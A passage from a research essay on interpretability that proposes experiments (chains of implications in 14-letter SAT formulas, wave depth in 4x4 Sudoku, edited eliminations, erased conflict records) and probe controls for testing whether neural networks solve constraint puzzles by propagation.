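| Effect of adding a true clue | Never reopens an option | Removes candidates | Can move a value either way | Can change any answer |
| Effect of renaming the letters | None | None | None, from the same starting values | Can change any answer |
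| No deduction available, as with x = y and y = z | Stops with options open | Finds both solutions | Stays in between or settles on one | Answers anyway |
| Effect of a false elimination | Consequences follow link by link | Consequences appear all at once | The value can drift back | No consistent consequences |

These are predictions for pure methods, and a real network might propagate for a while and then guess.

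*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares rival explanations by training probes on the quantities each algorithm would compute, then patching activations to see whether the model uses them. For a SAT formula, these quantities would be the options left after each round, the remaining candidate solutions, the total violation, and how often each letter was true in similar training formulas.

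### Fourteen letters

Puzzles that need long chains of deductions tend to be hard in other ways too. A small family of formulas can separate chain length from these other difficulties. Each formula has 14 letters, some of which form a chain. One clause makes x1 true, and rules such as "x1 implies x2" then force the rest of the chain in turn. The remaining letters can take either value. The network has to label every letter "true", "false" or "either".

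| | Chain of 4, 10 free | Chain of 12, 2 free | Three chains of 4, 2 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible assignments | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Solutions | 1,024 | 4 | 4 |
| Rounds of propagation | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Average random tries to find one solution | 16 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Propagation should take longer on the chain of 12 than on the single chain of 4. For a network that lists the solutions, the single chain of 4 should be harder, because it has 1,024 solutions and the chain of 12 has only 4. For a network that tests every assignment, the two should be equally hard.

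The three short chains control for the possibility that the network tries random assignments until one works. Such a network would also take longer on the chain of 12 than on the single chain of 4, but it would take as long on the three short chains as on the chain of 12. Propagation can work along all three short chains at once and finish in 4 rounds. The three short chains together have 12 clauses, the same number as the long chain.

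Testing all the assignments in parallel, with one neuron each, would take 16,384 neurons. That is 32 times as many as in the block that tested all 32 assignments in the network Palumbo and colleagues studied.

A relaxation might also be slower on the long chain, but it should settle the letters in a different order from propagation, which settles x12 last. In a relaxation, each letter has a value between 0 and 1, starting at one half. The starting clause adds a penalty of 1 − x1, and each rule "a implies b" adds a × (1 − b). If the network lowers the total penalty in small steps, x1 and x12 rise first, at the same speed. The letters between them don't move at first, because the rule before each one pushes it up exactly as hard as the rule after it pushes it down. The change then spreads inwards from both ends, reaching x6 and x7 last.

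The researcher should therefore record when each letter settles, since a good network may label all of them correctly. The formulas should also be built so that a network can't succeed by answering "true" for every letter that appears in a clause and "either" for the rest. Clauses such as "x1, or x14" include the free letters without restricting them, because x1 is true anyway. Adding "not" at random makes about half of the forced values false, and shuffling the names and clauses hides the order of the chain.

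### Shortcuts along the chain

A learned shortcut could undermine this design. If a network joins links into longer stretches, doubling the distance each round, it needs 2 rounds for a chain of 4 and 4 rounds for a chain of 12. The difference shrinks from 8 rounds to 2, which would be easy to miss.

Such shortcuts are common. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can follow *T* steps of any machine with a fixed number of states using only about log *T* layers. Some machines need even fewer. If the rules in the chain were "x1 equals x2" or "x2 differs from x3", the last letter would depend only on whether the number of "differs" rules was odd, which one layer can work out by counting. With ordinary training, transformers learned shortcuts for a wide range of machines.

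Rules with two premises, such as "x1 and x2 imply x3", make shortcuts harder but don't always prevent them. If the premises are always the two letters just before the conclusion, the network can treat each pair of letters as one of four states and still use doubling. The premises should therefore come from scattered places earlier in the chain.

Longer chains are another possible test, because the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found often failed on lengths absent from training. But a network that propagates constraints one round per layer would also fail on chains that need more rounds than it has layers.

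The timing of intermediate results is more informative. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They first predicted what probes and patching would show for each of several algorithms. The number of positions a probe could read correctly would grow linearly with depth if a model applied one rearrangement per layer, and exponentially if it used doubling. They found the exponential pattern and no evidence of step-by-step tracking.

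Some of the models also did a kind of pruning. They first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders (60 of the 120 for five objects), and then used doubling to find the right one among the rest. These models generally did worse on long sequences. Training runs that differed only in data order could produce different methods, so a researcher should run the 14-letter test on several trained networks. Li and colleagues stress that matching an algorithm's expected pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses it.

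### Measuring difficulty in waves

Most Sudoku studies rate difficulty by the number of clues or by how often a solver backtracks, and neither measures the length of a chain. In *What must be built in?*, Gao and Huang (2026) instead counted waves in 4×4 Sudoku, which has only 288 completed grids. A wave fills every cell that has one option left, all at once. They checked all 13.6 million puzzles with a unique solution and confirmed that waves alone solve every one. The number of waves a puzzle needs, from one to five, is an exact measure of its depth.

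They trained small spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and tested them on grids that did not appear in training:

| Network | 1 wave | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns one wave, which outside software repeats | 100% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| Recurrent, learns the full solution | 99.1% | 84.1% | 51.7% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Single pass, learns the full solution | 99.8% | 86.9% | 43.7% | 14.4% | 9.6% |

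The recurrent network solved 90.5% of new puzzles built on grids from training but only 55.8% of those built on other grids, so it relied heavily on remembered grids. A network can therefore do worse on long chains without following them, and that pattern alone doesn't show that it propagates until the chain gets too long.

Deeper puzzles are also harder in other ways. Puzzles with one wave averaged 5.5 empty cells, and those with five averaged 11.1. Apart from symmetries, there are only two types of 4×4 grid, and only one allows puzzles of four or five waves. When Gao and Huang held both factors constant in a regression, each extra wave still multiplied the odds of a correct solution by about 0.54 for the recurrent network and 0.40 for the single-pass one. The same analysis could be useful for HRM and TRM if someone measured the depth of the puzzles they solve.

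The network trained to fill in one wave at a time allows a better comparison than solve rates do. In 92.5% of its passes, it filled exactly the cells that the wave should fill. That is expected given its training, but the same result in a network trained only on finished grids would be good evidence of propagation.

Gao and Huang also report a misleading correlation with depth. They suspected that another network they had trained by reward failed on deep puzzles because its mistakes took longer to cause a visible dead end. The delay did grow with depth, but ending each attempt at the first fatal move only changed the solve rate from 61.5% to 63.0%, which is within the margin of error.

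The main limitation of 4×4 Sudoku is that it can always be solved by filling in cells that have only one option left, so it can't show how a network handles guessing or hidden singles that cell-by-cell propagation would miss.

### Writing in a false elimination

If a network stores options and uses them as a solver does, crossing one off should have predictable consequences, even when the rules didn't justify crossing it off. Take three more letters, a, b and c, with the rules "a implies b" and "b implies c" and no starting clause. All three are open until the researcher edits the network's activations:

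| Option the researcher removes | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a is false" | True | True after one round | True after two rounds |
| "b is false" | Open | True | True after one round |
| "b is true" | False after one round | False | Open |

Every other letter should keep its options. Editing b is the harder test, because the consequences should spread in only one direction. A network that had only learned that linked letters tend to agree would probably change both a and c. A network that stored the solutions for these letters would reach the same values as propagation without the delay. Removing "a is false" leaves only one solution, so b and c should settle together.

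Kniazev and Fijalkow came close to this test when they made their Sudoku network treat a 5 as already used. They could also have looked at a cell in the same row whose only options were 3 and 5. Removing the 5 leaves only the 3, so the neuron for that cell should activate, and the network should become more likely to write the 3. The choice of layers to edit would matter. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, the network's new choice was legal in only 60% to 65% of cases when they edited the last three layers, perhaps because the network had little computation left to adjust to the change.

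Accurate probes don't guarantee such an edit will work. When a model adds two numbers, each carry is a small deduction that the next digit depends on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to read the carries, and their accuracy stayed similar across layers and models. But pushing activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. The models might not use the information the probes read, or they might read it along a different direction.

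Testing a rule with two premises requires making two edits at once. Suppose the rule is "d and e together imply f", and all three letters are open. Making only d or only e true should leave f open, but making both true should force f to be true. A network that adds up evidence would instead raise its score for f a little with each edit.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why researchers often miss this kind of interaction. When researchers patch one component, the network recalculates the components after it, so many combinations of activations never occur. If the connections are idealised as linear and the explanations are cubic formulas, patching one place at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the possible differences when there are two places, or 71.4% when there are five. In 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two larger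 models, single patches never hid these differences completely. But in 171 of them, the interaction the researchers had predicted was over ten times more visible (in mean square) when they patched both places together.

### Removing one rule

In the chain of 12, suppose the researcher removes the component that applies "x5 implies x6", or blocks attention to that clause if the rule comes from the prompt. The network should still find that x1 to x5 are true, but it should no longer be able to determine x6 to x12. The later rules should still work, so if the researcher then makes x6 true, the network should find that x7 to x12 are true.

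This would show that the network applies the rule separately from the others, but not that the network uses propagation. A network that tests complete assignments with the same rule missing would accept 32 solutions instead of 4, and would also label x6 to x12 "either". To tell the two kinds of network apart, the researcher would have to check whether x7 to x12 settle one after another once x6 is true.

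Kniazev and Fijalkow removed single heads and used the right kind of control, a similar part of the grid that the removed head did not cover. But several heads often cover the same part, so removing all of them together would be a fairer test.

The choice of method can also change the result. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) used three methods to test whether information in HRM and TRM moves along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes. The Jacobian, which measures how each cell responds to tiny changes in the others, showed clear constraint structure. Patching and the removal of sparse autoencoder features gave results close to a random baseline. The paper concludes that the structure belongs to the whole state rather than to separate features or channels. Patching may instead have pushed the networks too far from their normal states for the pattern to persist.

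### Planting a conflict

If a network has learned a clause from a conflict, erasing its memory of the conflict should bring the mistake back. In the earlier eight-letter formula, the solver learned that x2 and x4 can't both be true. A network that learns the same clause should behave like this when it later reaches a branch where x1 is false:

| Earlier conflict? | Memory the researcher erases | x2 in the new branch | x4 in the new branch |
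|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | True | Can't be true |
| Yes | None | False | Open |
| No | None | True | Open |
| Yes | Record of the conflict | True | Open |
| Yes | Unrelated record of the same size | True | Can't be true |

The run with x2 false checks whether the network has become less likely to make x4 true in general. Erasing an unrelated record checks whether erasing any record causes the network to guess x4 again. If the mistake returns only when the conflict record is erased, that record probably prevented it.

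For each new formula, the researcher should confirm with an ordinary solver that the combination is impossible. Komissarov notes that a neural network's conflict score is evidence of a contradiction but not proof.

When the network writes out its steps, erasing the record may only require deleting text. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, software that manages the model's context can either discard a failed branch or replace it with a short summary. The summary contains the checker's reason for rejecting the branch, the first step the model tried there and the step that failed. A researcher could compare these two conditions with a third, in which the summary also lists x2 and x4 as the cause of the failure. If the model avoids x4 only in the third condition, it can use a learned clause but can't derive one.

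*Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026) tested a system in which a language model writes solver programs and keeps a record of its attempts. Removing the records of failed attempts lowered the share of valid results by 6.80 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether the model avoided the specific cause of each failure.

A network might also fail the test because it can't find the conflict in its context. Phua and colleagues ran into this problem when the record of visited nodes was scattered. The researcher should first put the conflict just before the new branch, then move it further back.

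### Controls

An intervention can change an answer just by damaging the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore compares the effect of deleting a property with that of deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletions do as much harm, there is no evidence that the network uses the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested an older deletion method, which repeatedly trains probes and deletes their directions, and found that random deletions did more harm than targeted ones in two of three cases. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which remove less unrelated information. Both would be worth trying on HRM, where deleting the violation probes' directions had about as little effect as deleting random ones.

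The main worry with probes is that the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations, then trained them again after giving each word a random part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still recommends this comparison.

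For Sudoku, a good equivalent would be to invent 27 groups of nine random cells and train probes to count the 5s in each invented group and in each real row, column and box. If the probes do as well on the invented groups as on the real ones, the network may just be keeping a record of the clues. The probes should count the 5s because an invented group can contain more than one.

Untrained networks are another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people. Standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe on a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. It also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks and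 with randomly rotated activations. Twenty random comparisons are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21.

As a simpler control, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) trains a second set of probes on the current token's vector before the transformer processes it. This shows how much a probe can predict from the input alone.

Controls are especially important when researchers allow complicated translations between activations and algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some translation can match any algorithm perfectly to any network, and its experiments found near-perfect matches even in networks with random weights. A researcher using complicated translations could therefore find both propagation and enumeration in the same network. The comparison is fair only if both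 algorithms are tested with the same kind of translation, preferably a linear one, and must pass the same step-by-step checks, such as those of Palumbo and colleagues.

Relabelled puzzles test whether the network depends on particular names, but they can't replace new puzzles. All the unfamiliar grids in Gao and Huang's main test were relabelled versions of training grids. When they instead held out some grids along with every relabelled version, the recurrent network solved only 33.7% of puzzles on those grids, compared with 92.4% on familiar ones. The network that learned one wave solved 98.5% of puzzles on the held-out grids and 99.5% on familiar ones.

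Finally, researchers should control for what plain propagation already explains. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the network's activations, then measures how much the activations improve the prediction. In the chain of 12, the baseline could be the options left after three rounds of propagation. If activations from the third layer help to predict x12, the network has either propagated further than three rounds or guessed. On boards like Komissarov's, where propagation accounts for 98.3% of the correct eliminations, this method would show whether the activations carry any information about the other 1.7%.
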